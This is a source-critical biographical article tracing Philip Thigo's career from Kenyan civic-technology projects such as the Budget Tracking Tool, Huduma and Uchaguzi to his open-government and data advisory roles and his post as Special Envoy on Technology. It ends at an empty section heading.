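# Philip Thigo: his career from Kenyan civic technology to Special Envoy on Technology

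## Education, first jobs abroad and return to Kenya

Philip Thigo, a Kenyan specialist in technology and public policy, is the country's Special Envoy on Technology, a post in the Executive Office of the President. He grew up in Kibera, Nairobi's largest slum, and worked in his late twenties and early thirties for a human rights organisation in Tunis. Back in Nairobi, he joined the Social Development Network (SODNET), an NGO where he helped build web and text-message services that let Kenyans look up spending on local projects, complain about public services and report on elections. He later advised the Deputy President's office on data and open government, and ran the Africa work of the Thunderbird School of Global Management, a business school at Arizona State University.

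His main posts, some with uncertain dates, are:

- Coordinator of the international youth programme at Foundation El Taller, Tunis: from about 2000 or 2001 to 2007 or 2008
- Program Associate at SODNET and co-founder of Infonet, its technology programme: from 2007 or 2008 until at least 2012
- Senior adviser in the Deputy President's office: by 2016, start date unclear
- Kenya's point of contact for the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments agree reform commitments with civil society: dates unclear
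- Africa director at Thunderbird: start date unclear, still in post in August 2024
- Member of the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI: appointed October 2023
- Special Envoy on Technology: start date unclear, in post by March 2025
- Ambassador for Kenya of WIPO GREEN, the green technology programme of the UN's intellectual property agency: from January 2026

The government posts are the hardest to date. Thigo was already a senior adviser in the Deputy President's office when he gave a talk in California in 2016, according to Occidental College's *Philip Thigo*. Open Government Partnership's *Philip Thigo* says he worked with the partnership for "many years" but gives no start or end date. The UN appointment has a firm date because the Kenyan press covered it, including The Star's *Public policy expert Philip Thigo appointed to UN advisory body on AI* (2023). Coverage of his job in Kenya was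 less consistent. The headline of Nairobi News' *Rachel Ruto’s employee speaks after landing top UN Artificial Intelligence position* described him as working for the President's wife, but the article called him an adviser to President William Ruto. Ten months later, he was evidently still both Thunderbird's Executive Director for Africa and a government adviser, according to The Star's *Philip Thigo, two other Kenyans honoured for contribution to AI development* (2024).

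### The sources for his early life

Most of the public information about Thigo's youth comes from Thigo himself. The fullest account is Mwanaspoti's *Philip Thigo’s journey from Kibera to global tech*, a long 2025 newspaper interview in which he looked back over more than three decades. He told part of the same story in *Technological Sovereignty and Human Connection*, an episode of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology podcast A Legacy of Purpose. The written version of the episode is a rough machine transcript.

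The next sources are the short biographies that conference organisers and employers publish, normally from text that the speaker supplies. They agree on a good deal, but this is weak confirmation. *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo*, from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), and the World Economic Forum's *Philip Thigo* describe one of his awards in almost the same words, which suggests a common source.

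Outside researchers have written about Thigo's projects rather than about him. In May 2010, well before he held any government post, *Tech for Transparency in Sub-Saharan Africa*, by the international blogging network Global Voices, named him as a co-founder of SODNET's Budget Tracking Tool. Later that year, the Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Impact case studies from middle income and developing countries* examined the tool as one of seven cases. Its research team looked for projects that already seemed successful and relied largely on earlier work by Global Voices, so the two studies are less independent than they appear. They still provide some check on what Thigo did at SODNET, but no comparable research covers his schooling or his years in Tunis.

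### School and university

Thigo lived in Kibera's Olympic estate and went to Olympic Primary School, which he described in the Mwanaspoti interview as "very tough". He had no particular profession in mind and, he said, no role models; he aimed to pass his exams and see what came next. When he was 15, his mother brought a computer home, and he practised on it until he could type 120 words a minute. He did not name his secondary school in the interview, and the official biographies omit it.

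Sources give two accounts of Thigo's university education. The American Academy of Achievement's *2012 Summit*, a record of a meeting in Washington that he attended as a delegate, describes him as a computer science graduate of the University of Nairobi. Social Watch's *Kenya*, a profile published a month before that meeting and based on a report by Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, introduced him with the phrase "After studying at Princeton and working abroad". The host of the MIT podcast also joked that he went to Princeton and she to Harvard, and later said that they had both studied in the United States. Thigo did not correct her either time.

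Both versions could be true if he took a degree in Nairobi and then spent a shorter period at Princeton. A full degree at Princeton before his job in Tunis seems unlikely, because he said on the same podcast that he first saw snow on a trip to New York just before that job, and a student in New Jersey would have seen it sooner. The World Economic Forum's list of organisations he has published with includes a "Fetzer—Woodrow Wilson Institute of International Development", and Princeton's school of public affairs carried Wilson's name until 2020. He may have had a fellowship or taken a short course there, but other institutions also use Wilson's name.

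No degree can be confirmed from this material. The Nairobi claim is the more specific because it includes a subject, but it has no graduation year and comes from a single biographical note. ECOSOC, the World Economic Forum and GBSN, a network of business schools, list no degree in their biographies of Thigo.

The Academy of Achievement also said that Thigo was on the team that first computerised Kenya's election process, but it gave neither the year nor the team's employer. Its biography mentions this work before his move to Tunis, so it may refer to the general election of December 1997, when he was 22. He did not mention the work in either interview, which is odd because he later became known for election monitoring. The claim needs better evidence than one line in a delegate's biography.

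### A job offer in New York

Thigo told Mwanaspoti that he volunteered for an organisation in 2000 and was selected as a youth delegate to a UN conference. There he registered women from grassroots groups, who were queuing by the dozen. He typed faster than the other volunteers and registered more women, which caught the attention of Corinne Kumar, an Indian activist whom he described as a sociologist.

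The conference was the Commission on the Status of Women, which meets in New York each March. Thigo said on the podcast that Kumar put $1,300 on the table and told him she ran an organisation with a head office in Tunisia and other offices in Bangalore, Cape Town and Geneva. He could spend the money on what he was already doing or use it to fly to one of those places and start something different. "That was my job interview", he said. She added that Nelson Mandela was the organisation's president, which Thigo admitted was a hook for a young African. He took the cash home to Nairobi, where he and his mother thought about the school fees it could cover, and then left for Tunis.

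The two accounts are consistent except for a small discrepancy in the date. He thought he was 22 or 23 at the time, but he was due to turn 50 in July 2025, so he would have been 24 in March 2000. Either the trip took place a year or two earlier or, 25 years later, he was slightly wrong about his age. The date "2000" is therefore best read as approximate.

### El Taller and the Tunis years

Kumar's organisation was El Taller, Spanish for "the workshop". It began on 20 November 1991 in Santiago, Chile, according to *El Taller International*, an entry in UIA's yearbook of international organisations. Global Hand's *Foundation El Taller* gives the year as 1992 and the country as Tunisia. El Taller worked with NGOs and social movements on what it saw as the structural causes of poverty and dispossession. It favoured non-violent change and had links to the World Social Forum, the large annual gathering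 of critics of economic globalisation.

El Taller's best-known activity, the World Courts of Women, was Kumar's own. In Soulveda's *World Courts of Women*, Kumar, by then El Taller's Secretary General, described the courts as public hearings without legal force, where women testify about violence and injustice in their own words, including the emotion that lawyers had told them to leave out. The first took place in Lahore in 1992, and each needs at least two years of preparation with local NGOs, lawyers, academics and artists. Gender Security Project's *World Courts of Justice* describes El Taller as a Tunis-based human rights group and credits Kumar with inspiring the hearings.

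Thigo worked on a different programme. According to the American Academy of Achievement, he spent six years at El Taller's Tunis headquarters as coordinator of its international youth programme and organised activities in ten countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and South America. Later biographies describe his role as more senior. GBSN, for example, listed Foundation El Taller among the places where he had held "executive positions". The Academy's earlier description is probably more reliable, because it names a specific job and was written within about five years of his leaving.

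Little is known about Thigo's day-to-day work. He had to learn French, and he said on the podcast that he speaks Arabic. He also recalled that Tunis had good internet connections and hosted the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting, in 2005. He said Kumar could see what he might do with technology, but did not say whether El Taller ever gave him such work.

### The 2007 election and the rise of civic technology

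Thigo returned to Kenya around the time of a disputed presidential election. The country voted on 27 December 2007, and three days later the electoral commission declared President Mwai Kibaki the winner over Raila Odinga. Odinga's supporters rejected the count, and international observers also had serious doubts about it. The violence that followed, much of it between ethnic groups, killed more than 1,000 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes before the two sides agreed to share power at the end of February 2008.

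The government banned live news broadcasts as the result came out, and Kenyans turned to blogs and text messages. In the first days of January, the lawyer and blogger Ory Okolloh suggested that somebody map reports of the violence. A handful of volunteers built the site within days and called it Ushahidi, Swahili for "testimony". Witnesses sent in reports by text message, email or web form, and the site showed each one at its location. That June, Radio Radicale's *Interview with Ory Okolloh* (2008) introduced her as one of the founders. The group later gave the software away so that others could run their own maps.

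Ushahidi became the most famous Kenyan example of civic technology, meaning software and phone services that help citizens get public information, report problems or hold officials to account. Okolloh had earlier helped start Mzalendo, a website that follows the work of Kenya's parliament. *Technology for Transparency*, Rising Voices' survey of similar projects around the world, cites Mzalendo as an example. The violence gave the field a more urgent purpose, though other conditions were also necessary.

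Kenya had only 4 million internet users in 2010 but more than 19 million mobile phone users, according to World Bank figures in Global Voices' *Technology for Transparency* (2010). A service that worked by text message could therefore reach almost five times as many people as a website could. Kenyans had also been among the first in the world to use their phones for banking, so they were already used to sending a text to get something done.

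Another was that many people expected nothing from official channels. The extreme case was an election commission that half the country disbelieved, but Thigo told Sida about an older and more ordinary example. He said the Kibera of his childhood was full of suggestion boxes but had no "response boxes". Foreign donors were also willing to pay for attempts to fix this. The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Britain's aid ministry belonged to the donor group behind the Rising Voices survey, and Sida and the UN supported SODNET's complaints service, Huduma.

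### Coming home, and SODNET

Thigo told Mwanaspoti that he moved back "just after post-election violence", which would mean 2008. He sold everything he had in Tunisia and arrived with no job. He had contacts, so he was not afraid of being unable to earn a living, but after eight years away he felt like "a foreigner in my own country" and had to make new friends. In the earlier Sida profile, he said he had moved back because Kenya needed his skills.

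The American Academy of Achievement gives a different sequence, in which he spent six years in Tunis, returned in 2007 and then became Program Associate for Strategy and Partnerships at SODNET. This would put him in Nairobi by the week of the election at the latest.

One of his own stories gives some support to the earlier date. During the violence, he said, an armed mob stopped his car at a roadblock in Molo, a town in the Rift Valley, and let him go only because two of the men knew him from a peace project with a local youth group. So he was in Kenya at the time, at least on a visit, and had worked there before. He may have come back in stages, and "no job" may describe a gap of a few months. The only year any biography gives for his start at SODNET is 2007, but 2008 fits his own account better, and no contract or staff list confirms either year. He was certainly at SODNET by May 2010,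 when Global Voices interviewed him about the Budget Tracking Tool.

SODNET was a civic organisation rather than a technology company. It dates from 1994, according to Social Watch, an international network of citizens' groups that monitor whether governments keep their promises on poverty and gender equality. SODNET's stated purpose was to fight the causes and consequences of poverty and disempowerment, mainly by giving local communities a place to exchange knowledge and voice their concerns. It was also Social Watch's focal point in Kenya, working with groups such as the Kenya Human Rights Commission and a network that campaigned on the national debt. This work already gave SODNET reason to ask where public money went and whether clinics had medicine. Infonet, the programme Thigo co-founded there, used the web and phones to address those questions.

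Thigo did not do this alone, although Occidental College, for instance, later introduced him as "the founder of INFONET". In July 2011 the head of Benetech, an American nonprofit that makes software for social causes, met Thigo and his colleague John Kipchumbah in Nairobi. He already knew of Kipchumbah. Benetech's *Kipp and Philip of the Social Development Network in east Africa* recounts that Kipchumbah had trained years before on Martus, Benetech's program for recording human rights abuses, and had been helping groups in the region to use it. Over dinner, Kipchumbah explained that he and Thigo had moved into budgets, public services and elections because they expected progress there to improve human rights as well. The head of Benetech was impressed, but he was reporting what his hosts had told him and had not tested the tools himself.

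Infonet depended on grants. A second Social Watch notice titled *Kenya* reports that the Indigo Trust, a London foundation that funds technology projects in Africa, gave Infonet £30,750 towards salaries. At a conference the trust held that December, Thigo argued for "people first, not technology first", and said funders should support the slow work of keeping a project going as well as the people with new ideas.

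## The SODNET tools for budgets, public services and elections

### The Budget Tracking Tool

SODNET's first well-known tool tracked the Constituencies Development Fund (CDF), which pays for local projects, such as classrooms and water points, in each parliamentary constituency. Members of parliament have a lot of influence over which projects get money, but Thigo told Global Voices that they are also supposed to consult residents. Residents who did not know what their MP had promised, or how much a project had received, had no basis for objecting.

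Thigo told Global Voices that the ministries were more or less willing to share their data and had already tried to put it online, but lacked the skills to build a database that an ordinary person could search. Before starting on the software, he and Kipchumbah toured the country asking people what they wanted to know. Thigo worried that a tool nobody needed would be "wowed, wowed, and then just go dead". The two men then built a website where anyone could look up a constituency's projects, and a script that replied automatically to text messages. Partner NGOs supplied some of the data.

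This invented example shows how a query could lead to an audit. A resident who walks past a half-built classroom every day sends a text asking about projects in the constituency. The script searches the database and texts back a list of projects with the sum allocated to each, which shows that the classroom was allocated enough money to finish it. The resident comments on the project's page and asks a local group for help, an option that Information Activism's *Infonet* describes. The group then carries out a social audit. It visits the site, compares the building with the record, asks the CDF committee for receipts and presents its findings at a public meeting. The audit takes days of work by people who can read a budget and are willing to risk angering an MP.

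In May 2010 the tool was receiving 4,000 to 4,500 queries a month, an average of about 20 for each of Kenya's 210 constituencies at the time. Global Voices did not report how many people sent the queries or how many came by text message. One NGO preparing an audit could easily account for dozens. Few visitors had left comments on the site.

There is one reported case of the tool exposing misuse. Global Voices wrote that analysis of the tool's data had uncovered a major corruption scandal at the Ministry of Water and that a number of officials lost their jobs. The scandal may well have happened, but the evidence for the tool's part in it is thin. Global Voices gave no names, date or sum of money. The tool mainly covered constituency projects, so it is unclear how its data could have exposed a ministry. Three researchers who came to Nairobi that August, looking for projects that had made a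 difference, did not mention the case.

### Who used the budget data

Archon Fung, Hollie Russon Gilman and Jennifer Shkabatur, all then at Harvard, wrote the Transparency and Accountability Initiative study of seven projects. They were in Nairobi from 22 to 27 August 2010 and looked at both the Budget Tracking Tool and the election platform Uchaguzi. They found that NGOs were the budget tool's main users, and that ordinary people occasionally requested information but rarely went on to monitor a project.

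They explain that misspent project money is harder to notice than overcharging by a taxi driver, which a passenger spots at once and has a reason to complain about. Someone who challenges an MP may suffer for it and will probably achieve nothing unless the neighbours join in, so each person has a reason to wait for the others. An NGO that already campaigns on water or health is better placed to act, because the figures help its existing work and politicians find an NGO harder to ignore than a single voter. But some NGOs lacked the skills or staff to use the data, and those that could use it still depended on their local reputation and on a CDF committee willing to answer.

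This is plausible, but the researchers heard it mostly from organisations. They list 15 interviewees on the budget tool, of whom four worked at SODNET and most of the rest belonged to other groups. They identify none as an ordinary user, although their list for a Chilean complaints website includes one. They also did not count how many audits the tool had led to or how many projects improved afterwards.

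According to the study, SODNET's founders understood from the outset that budget data would mostly help established NGOs, and they planned a separate service, Huduma, for the general public. Thigo later gave Sida a different account, which Social Watch republished. He said the original idea had been to track the budget, but "it was just too abstract for ordinary people". That sounds as if SODNET learned this along the way, which fits better with the months of text-message queries and the tour of the country.

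The budget tool came to fit the needs of NGOs more closely. SODNET named it Ugatuzi, Swahili for devolution, and added each project's timetable, current status and payments over several years. Social Watch said that organised community groups could use this version to add comments and identify corruption, but did not mention individual residents doing so.

### Huduma and the missing replies

Huduma means "service" in Swahili. SODNET's complaints service is separate from the Kenyan government's later Huduma Centres, which MIT GOV/LAB's *Market and People Solutions to Access and Accountability* (2023) describes as public kiosks where people use electronic government services in person.

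In the plan that Fung and his co-authors recorded, a resident would text Huduma to report a problem, such as a clinic running out of medicine. Huduma would acknowledge the message, check it and forward it to whoever was responsible for the clinic. It would also put the complaint on a public map and add it to a "dashboard" comparing the performance of different agencies. Once the agency reported the problem solved, Huduma would ask the resident to confirm this, since an official could otherwise close a complaint without doing anything. But the design relied on agencies choosing to take part, with bad publicity as the only penalty for those that did not.

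Huduma launched later than SODNET had hoped. In August 2010, the researchers thought it was about to launch, but The Next Web's *Huduma crowdsources reports on government effectiveness in Kenya* (2011) announced the launch the following May. The team planned to begin in five constituencies with health and education, then add water, infrastructure and governance. By the time of the Sida profile, people had sent several hundred reports. Some concerned doctors who had to operate without anaesthetic, HIV patients who had not received their drugs, and schools that charged high fees when education was supposed to be free.

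The complaints were serious, but there is no sign that they produced results. In *When Does ICT Enabled Citizen Voice*, Peixoto and Fox (2016) compared 23 digital platforms for the World Bank and looked for clear evidence that a government or service provider had acted. They reported that Huduma received 3,000 complaints by text, email and Twitter, none of which was resolved. That is a very poor result, even allowing generously for problems that agencies may have fixed without telling Huduma. The figure comes from a 2012 assessment by Bott and Young, so it covers only the early period.

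MajiVoice, a Kenyan service that handles complaints about water, did much better than Huduma. Peixoto and Fox gave it a high score because it had solved a growing share of complaints and halved its response time. In a survey, 60% of its customers were satisfied. The main reason for the gap is probably that the government led MajiVoice, whereas Huduma came from outside government and had to persuade staff it did not employ to act, though the two services also differed in the range of complaints they took.

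Infonet kept pursuing the idea. Social Watch's *In Kenya Huduma seeks to improve public service delivery* (October 2013) described feedback loops that would give people a response in real time, and announced a survey of public services in the pilot areas to guide the campaign. It gave no example of a complaint that an authority had settled.

### Uchaguzi and the 2010 referendum

Uchaguzi, from the Swahili word for choosing, had a more specific job and a deadline. On 4 August 2010 Kenyans voted on a new constitution, and the organisers wanted to hear quickly about violence, intimidation or problems at polling stations. They adapted Ushahidi's mapping software, and each partner brought something different:

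- **Ushahidi** provided the software, the developers and many of the volunteers.
- **SODNET** provided 3018, the short code to which people sent their texts.
- **CRECO**, the Constitution and Reform Education Consortium, supplied election monitors and dealt with the electoral commission.
- **Uraia, Hivos and Twaweza** gave further support.

Social Watch's *Technology transforms election monitoring in Kenya* (2010), a press release issued the day before the vote, puts the number of monitors at 500, while the main study of the project puts it at about 550. The organisers advertised the short code on the front of the Daily Nation newspaper, on television and radio, and on screens in grocery shops. They also sent 20,000 text messages.

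That main study is Knight Foundation's *Uchaguzi*, a 2012 case study by Jennifer Chan of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, with Ushahidi's involvement. It shows how messages moved through the system. Monitors carried a card listing 48 numbered types of event and texted the matching number, while members of the public described what they had seen in their own words. Volunteers at iHub, a technology workspace in Nairobi, and 10 or 11 staff at CRECO's office sorted the messages and placed them on the map. If a report needed checking and CRECO had a monitor nearby, it could ask that person to look. CRECO then passed urgent problems to the electoral commission.

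In one case that went through every stage, monitors noticed posters that showed the wrong voting colours. The "Yes" side used green and the "No" side red. The monitors reported the posters to Uchaguzi, and CRECO's network confirmed the problem with photographs. The commission then helped remove the posters.

Uchaguzi received 2,525 messages, from which volunteers produced 1,523 reports. They verified 51% of these and marked 149 as "action taken". A live log quoted by Global Voices (2010) showed a verification rate of almost 80%, but that was at one in the morning, before the polls opened, when there were only 413 reports.

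Volunteers marked 1,515 of the 1,523 reports as "actionable", although nearly half were in the category "Everything Fine". The partners had never agreed on what "actionable" meant. The case study also lists 1,573 messages that came from Uwiano, a separate service run by the peace group PeaceNet with the UN Development Programme and the electoral commission. If they are part of the total, as its summary implies, the 550 monitors and everyone who wrote directly to Uchaguzi sent fewer than 1,000 messages between them. The two services had similar short codes, one free and one costing five shillings a text, and people mixed them up.

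It is also hard to accept the Transparency and Accountability Initiative study's claim that the government responded to most reports. The 149 cases of action are less than 10% of the total and, according to the case study, came about mainly through CRECO's network. Excluding the "Everything Fine" reports, which needed no response, raises the share to about 19%. Fung and his colleagues may have counted an acknowledgement as a response. Their listed interviewees on Uchaguzi were from SODNET, Ushahidi and related groups, and none were from the commission, so they probably got the claim from the organisers.

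### Mixing the crowd with trained observers

The organisers had planned to keep messages from the public separate from those sent by CRECO's monitors, and to use the monitors' messages to check the public's. On the day, the software could not separate them, so nobody can now tell how many of the verified reports came from the public, or whether the public reported anything that the monitors had missed.

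Reports from monitors and reports from the public support different conclusions. A monitor goes to a known place with a checklist and reports good news as well as bad, so a hundred monitors can give some idea of how common a problem is. Members of the public write when something strikes them and they have heard of the service. They can reveal an incident where no monitor is present, but ten texts about one town might reflect ten incidents, one incident with ten witnesses or a well-organised party. According to Fung and his co-authors, the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, had already noted that such reports were difficult to reconcile with professional standards.

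SODNET's other project, Huduma, added to the trouble. The partners had planned to run the referendum service on it and had based much of the volunteers' training on it. Three weeks before the vote, they decided that Huduma would not be ready and went back to customising Ushahidi's existing software. One participant thought a different decision at this point could have made a big difference. Almost everyone quoted on planning in the case study wanted to start earlier, preferably six months to a year before a vote.

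Chan called the project a success overall. It gave people a new way to report problems, and Kenyan television showed its information in prime time for two days. But Ushahidi helped assess its own work, and the study included no interviews with the monitors or the public.

### Later elections and the nine-country claim

Uchaguzi ran again at Kenya's general election in March 2013. This was a harder test because power was at stake and the previous presidential vote had led to deadly violence. In July 2011, Kipchumbah and Thigo had told Benetech about their plans for the election. The 2010 figures are weak evidence of how well the platform coped in 2013, and Thigo's own role that year is unclear.

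His GBSN biography credits him with co-creating Uchaguzi "to monitor Elections in over 9 Countries in Africa", but only Kenya and Tanzania have a documented project of that name. Benetech also mentioned a similar project in Uganda. The team used Uchaguzi for Tanzania's 2010 election, when around 4,000 messages overwhelmed the volunteers, who were calling people back to check that they were trusted sources.

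The Knight Foundation case study also mentions election monitoring with Ushahidi's software in Zambia, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Burundi, and Global Voices adds Sudan and Togo. Together with Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, that makes nine countries, still at least one short of the biography's "over 9". Even this count is generous, because anybody could use Ushahidi's free software without involving SODNET. Thigo may have advised some of these projects, but without evidence that he did, the biography appears to credit him with other people's work.

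### Who founded what

Thigo's strongest claim as a creator is to the Budget Tracking Tool. Global Voices named him and Kipchumbah as its creators while it was still new, when both men could have corrected the report. The Living Library later called Thigo "the creator", omitting Kipchumbah.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for Huduma, depending on whom the journalist had spoken to. The Next Web, which interviewed Ushahidi's co-founder Erik Hersman, presented it as an Ushahidi product. Benton Institute's *Mobile, Citizen-Driven Service Bridges Reporting Gap in Aid Industry* credited the launch to the UN Millennium Campaign, whose director it quoted. A 2013 Social Watch notice lists Infonet, the UN campaign and the African Institute for Health and Development together. SODNET was already describing the idea to researchers in August 2010, so the GBSN biography's term "co-created" seems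 fair.

The "co-" label is also fair for Uchaguzi, if it can cover a large group. Jessica Heinzelman managed the project, and Linda Kamau led the technical work, drawing on her experience of election monitoring in Burundi. The night before the referendum, Thigo posted links to Kenyan news streams in the project's live log. On referendum day he sat next to Hersman and passed information between SODNET and Ushahidi. He was acting as a coordinator, which was useful in a project where several partners complained about poor communication.

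According to the same biography, Thigo co-created Apps4Africa, a competition for African software developers, with the US State Department. The biography does not describe his role in the competition.

### Money, and what became of the tools

The Hewlett Foundation's *Social Development Network* (2010) records a one-year grant of $150,000 to Infonet, starting in September 2010. This was 45.3% of the project's budget, which implies a total of about $330,000. Part of the grant was for outside experts to help Infonet set out its theory of change, or how its tools were supposed to lead to better government. The Indigo Trust gave £30,750 for salaries.

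Salaries fit Thigo's "people first, not technology first" argument, and so does the history of his own tools. Huduma's software collected thousands of complaints, but few officials, if any, were prepared to deal with them. Uchaguzi got its posters removed because CRECO had monitors on the spot and could reach the commission. Thigo had told Sida that phones and computers were not enough and that people needed to see results, but the 2012 assessment suggests that Huduma's users saw none.

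Infonet had left SODNET by October 2013 and later received grants under the name INFONET Africa. In February 2017 the Ford Foundation (2017) gave it $200,000 to monitor public budgets with digital tools. That June the Ford Foundation (2017) gave it another $150,000 for an information centre for that year's general election. The work on budgets and elections therefore continued after Thigo moved into government, although neither grant notice names Ugatuzi or Uchaguzi. Neither notice mentions complaints about public services, which were Huduma's focus.

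## Government adviser on open data and Africa director at Thunderbird

### From Infonet to the Deputy President's office

Thigo seems to have entered government through the statistical work of Infonet, the NGO he had co-founded. In late August 2015, Infonet and several partners held a national data forum, co-hosted by the office of Deputy President William Ruto. More than 300 people attended, according to *Towards a Data Revolution in Kenya* (2016) by PASGR, a research network that helped organise the forum. Ruto opened it and launched a national partnership in which officials, companies, academics and NGOs would improve the data Kenya used for planning. According to Infonet's own *National Partnership for Sustainable Development*, Infonet led the project and acted as the partnership's secretariat.

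In the same year, that office took over Kenya's work with the Open Government Partnership (OGP) from the technology ministry, according to *A Decade of Review* (2023), a study by Mzalendo Trust, the NGO that represents civil society in the Kenyan process. Thigo was a senior adviser there by the time he gave his 2016 talk in California, and he probably started in 2015 or 2016. Occidental College also said that he worked in the private sector and as a consultant to the government, so he may have been a contractor rather than a civil servant.

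Sources give different titles for Thigo's government work. In *Data for the Global Goals & National Priorities*, a set of slides from 2018, he called himself "Lead, Data & Innovation" in the Executive Office of the Deputy President. Open Government Partnership's profile lists him as a "Senior Advisor" on data and open government, while GBSN lists him as a "Technical Advisor at the Presidency" on the same subjects. These may be different contracts or different descriptions of one job.

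Ruto is the only Deputy President Thigo is known to have served. When Ruto became President in September 2022, Rigathi Gachagua succeeded him as deputy, but the OGP work moved to the new Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary. In July 2023 Mzalendo Trust described Thigo as the President's adviser and still the OGP point of contact, so he appears to have followed Ruto rather than stayed in the Deputy President's office.

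### How the OGP works

Eight governments founded the OGP in 2011, and Kenya joined that year. Membership is voluntary. Each government works with civil society to write an action plan, normally for two years, and divides each commitment in it into milestones that an outsider can check. The OGP's Independent Reporting Mechanism, which cannot force a government to act, then reviews the plan, usually with a local researcher. It first assesses how much the commitments could achieve, and later how fully they were carried out and whether they made the government more open.

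Kenya's fourth plan, for 2020–2022, shows how the drafting works. Officials and NGOs first met in an open forum to propose and rank ideas. Smaller groups, with members from both sides, then wrote the commitments, and a joint committee approved them. The Open Government Partnership's *IRM Action Plan Review* (2022) found this a clear improvement on the third plan, for which Kenya had failed to meet the minimum standard for public influence.

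The point of contact coordinates all this for the government. Thigo told reviewers in November 2021 that Kenya had set up a national secretariat in 2019 to do this. He was one of its five members, alongside an OGP employee, two people from NGOs and Sharon Sambu, an official assigned to the work full-time. The secretariat prepared meetings, wrote to the agencies responsible for each commitment and drafted the action plans, according to Open Government Partnership's *Kenya Transitional Results Report 2018–2021* (2023).

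Thigo coordinated the plan but did not control the agencies that had to deliver it. Mzalendo Trust found that many officials treated the OGP as extra work. Some NGOs had to explain it to officials whose own institutions were listed in the plan. Kenya had also never given the commitments their own budget, so they depended on donors or on agencies' existing work. The reviews therefore measure the whole government's performance and are a poor guide to Thigo's.

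In a study for Mzalendo Trust, Steph Muchai named Thigo among the "champions in government" whom interviewees praised. This is useful evidence of his standing among colleagues, but it is not independent, because Muchai had served with him on the secretariat and Thigo was one of the interviewees.

Kenya's record across the four plans was modest, both before and after his office became involved:

| Plan | Government lead | Commitments | Complete | Not started |
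|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First, 2012–2013 | Technology ministry | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Second, 2016–2018 | Deputy President's office and ICT Authority | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Third, 2018–2021 | Deputy President's office | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth, 2020–2022 | Deputy President's office until after the 2022 elections | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) End-of-Term Report (2016-2018)* (2020) is the source for the shared leadership of the second plan. The table leaves out partial progress, which could matter. Under the third plan, for example, the Business Registration Service created a register of the people who really own Kenyan companies. Procurement officials could consult it, but Open Government Partnership's *Kenya Open Government Journey* (2025) described it as not yet public.

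### What the fourth plan delivered

Reviewers found that only one or two of the fourth plan's eight commitments were substantially complete. The summary of Open Government Partnership's *IRM Results Report* (2023) lists only access to information as substantially complete, but the annex gives access to justice the same rating. Progress on the other commitments was limited. The reviewers mainly blamed the pandemic and the August 2022 elections, along with shortages of money and staff.

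The Deputy President's office was joint leader of one commitment and a supporting agency for two others, according to a draft of the Government of Kenya's plan, *NAP IV Open Recovery Open Resilience*.

Commitment 3, on open data for development, was the closest to Thigo's field. The Kenya Space Agency, the ICT Authority and several county bodies led it. They were to publish more data, especially maps and satellite data, for use in farming, health and disaster planning. Before the results were known, Open Government Partnership reviewers rated its potential as modest. They thought the data would mostly serve other officials, and the plan did not explain how citizens might use it.

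Open Government Partnership rated the commitment's completion as limited and saw no early sign that it had opened up government. Eighteen counties had working laboratories for digital mapping, and 20 more were arranging grants for them. Seven of Kenya's 47 counties had approved a land-use plan. The draft had promised help to at least five, but the reviewers did not say whether the commitment had helped any of the seven. They found no evidence that counties had added the locations of building projects to their budgets, which would have served much the same purpose as SODNET's Budget Tracking Tool.

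Commitment 4, led by the Senate, covered public participation and a more open parliament. Parliament broadcast its main sessions and posted summaries of its business on social media. The Senate passed a bill on public participation, the more ambitious part of the commitment, but the National Assembly did not. Parliament opened none of the five service centres it had promised outside the capital.

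The Deputy President's office had most responsibility for Commitment 8, which it led with the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman. The aim was to establish the OGP firmly enough in government to survive a change of leadership. Officials and NGOs held review meetings, and counties learned from one another. But the reviewers received no evidence on three of the seven milestones, and a fourth moved forward only in 2023, after the plan had ended. They noted that the election had affected this commitment particularly badly because Ruto, who co-led it, was a leading candidate for president. Even for this commitment, it is hard to tell how much of the work was Thigo's. The third plan, published by Open Government Partnership, listed the legal adviser Korir Sing'Oei as the contact person for the equivalent commitment.

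Kenya also broke one of the OGP's basic rules. Its OGP website was down for most of the period, so the public could not see how the government had drafted the plan or what it had done since. This is the failing in the review most closely related to the secretariat's coordinating work, though the reviewers held the government responsible without naming an office.

### Data for the development goals

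The 2015 forum had to address a shortage of data. Kenya had carried out its household budget survey, the source of its poverty figures, only once during the 15 years of the UN's Millennium Development Goals, so nobody could tell whether poverty was rising or falling. The Sustainable Development Goals that followed had 169 targets and more than 230 indicators, about four times the previous number of indicators.

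The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data began in September 2015 to help with this. It is a network through which governments, companies, researchers and NGOs share data, money and technical skills. In a 2018 article for Apolitical, a company that runs a network for public officials, Thigo argued that governments overlook poor people when they plan without evidence and need outside partners to fill the gaps.

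Accounts of who founded the network vary. Thigo's article says that Kenya founded it with the United States, Britain, Mexico, Senegal and France. GBSN says that Thigo himself co-founded it with colleagues from the American, Colombian and British governments and from business. Kenya's role as a founder is better supported than Thigo's. His documented role, which he held by August 2018, was national focal point, the person who dealt with the network on Kenya's behalf, according to The EastAfrican's *Two Kenyans among top digital advocates* (2018).

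One of the network's projects was the Africa Regional Data Cube, which launched in Kenya in May 2018 and covered Kenya, Ghana, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Tanzania. Satellites photograph the same ground repeatedly, but clouds, camera angles and changes of instrument make the raw images hard to compare. A data cube corrects the images, aligns them and stacks them by date. An official can then check whether a lake has shrunk over 17 years without first cleaning thousands of images.

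In Kenya, agencies and outside groups developed trial uses for farming, forest cover, water, land degradation and urban growth. The Kenya Space Agency offered free weekly training. But data owners were often unwilling to share their data, the ICT Authority struggled to collect it, and licences were an obstacle for private companies. Open Government Partnership reviewers rated the third plan's commitment on this kind of data as limited. They described people building the tool and learning to use it, a stage that comes before a ministry changes a decision because of it.

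As a policy adviser, Thigo probably promoted the Data Cube and brought agencies together. Nothing suggests that he designed the software. The Deputy President's office took part in the project, and GBSN says Thigo worked to bring it about. He then joined the founding steering committee of Digital Earth Africa, a similar service for the whole continent, and later its technical advisory committee.

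### Agriculture, the UNDP and the Apolitical list

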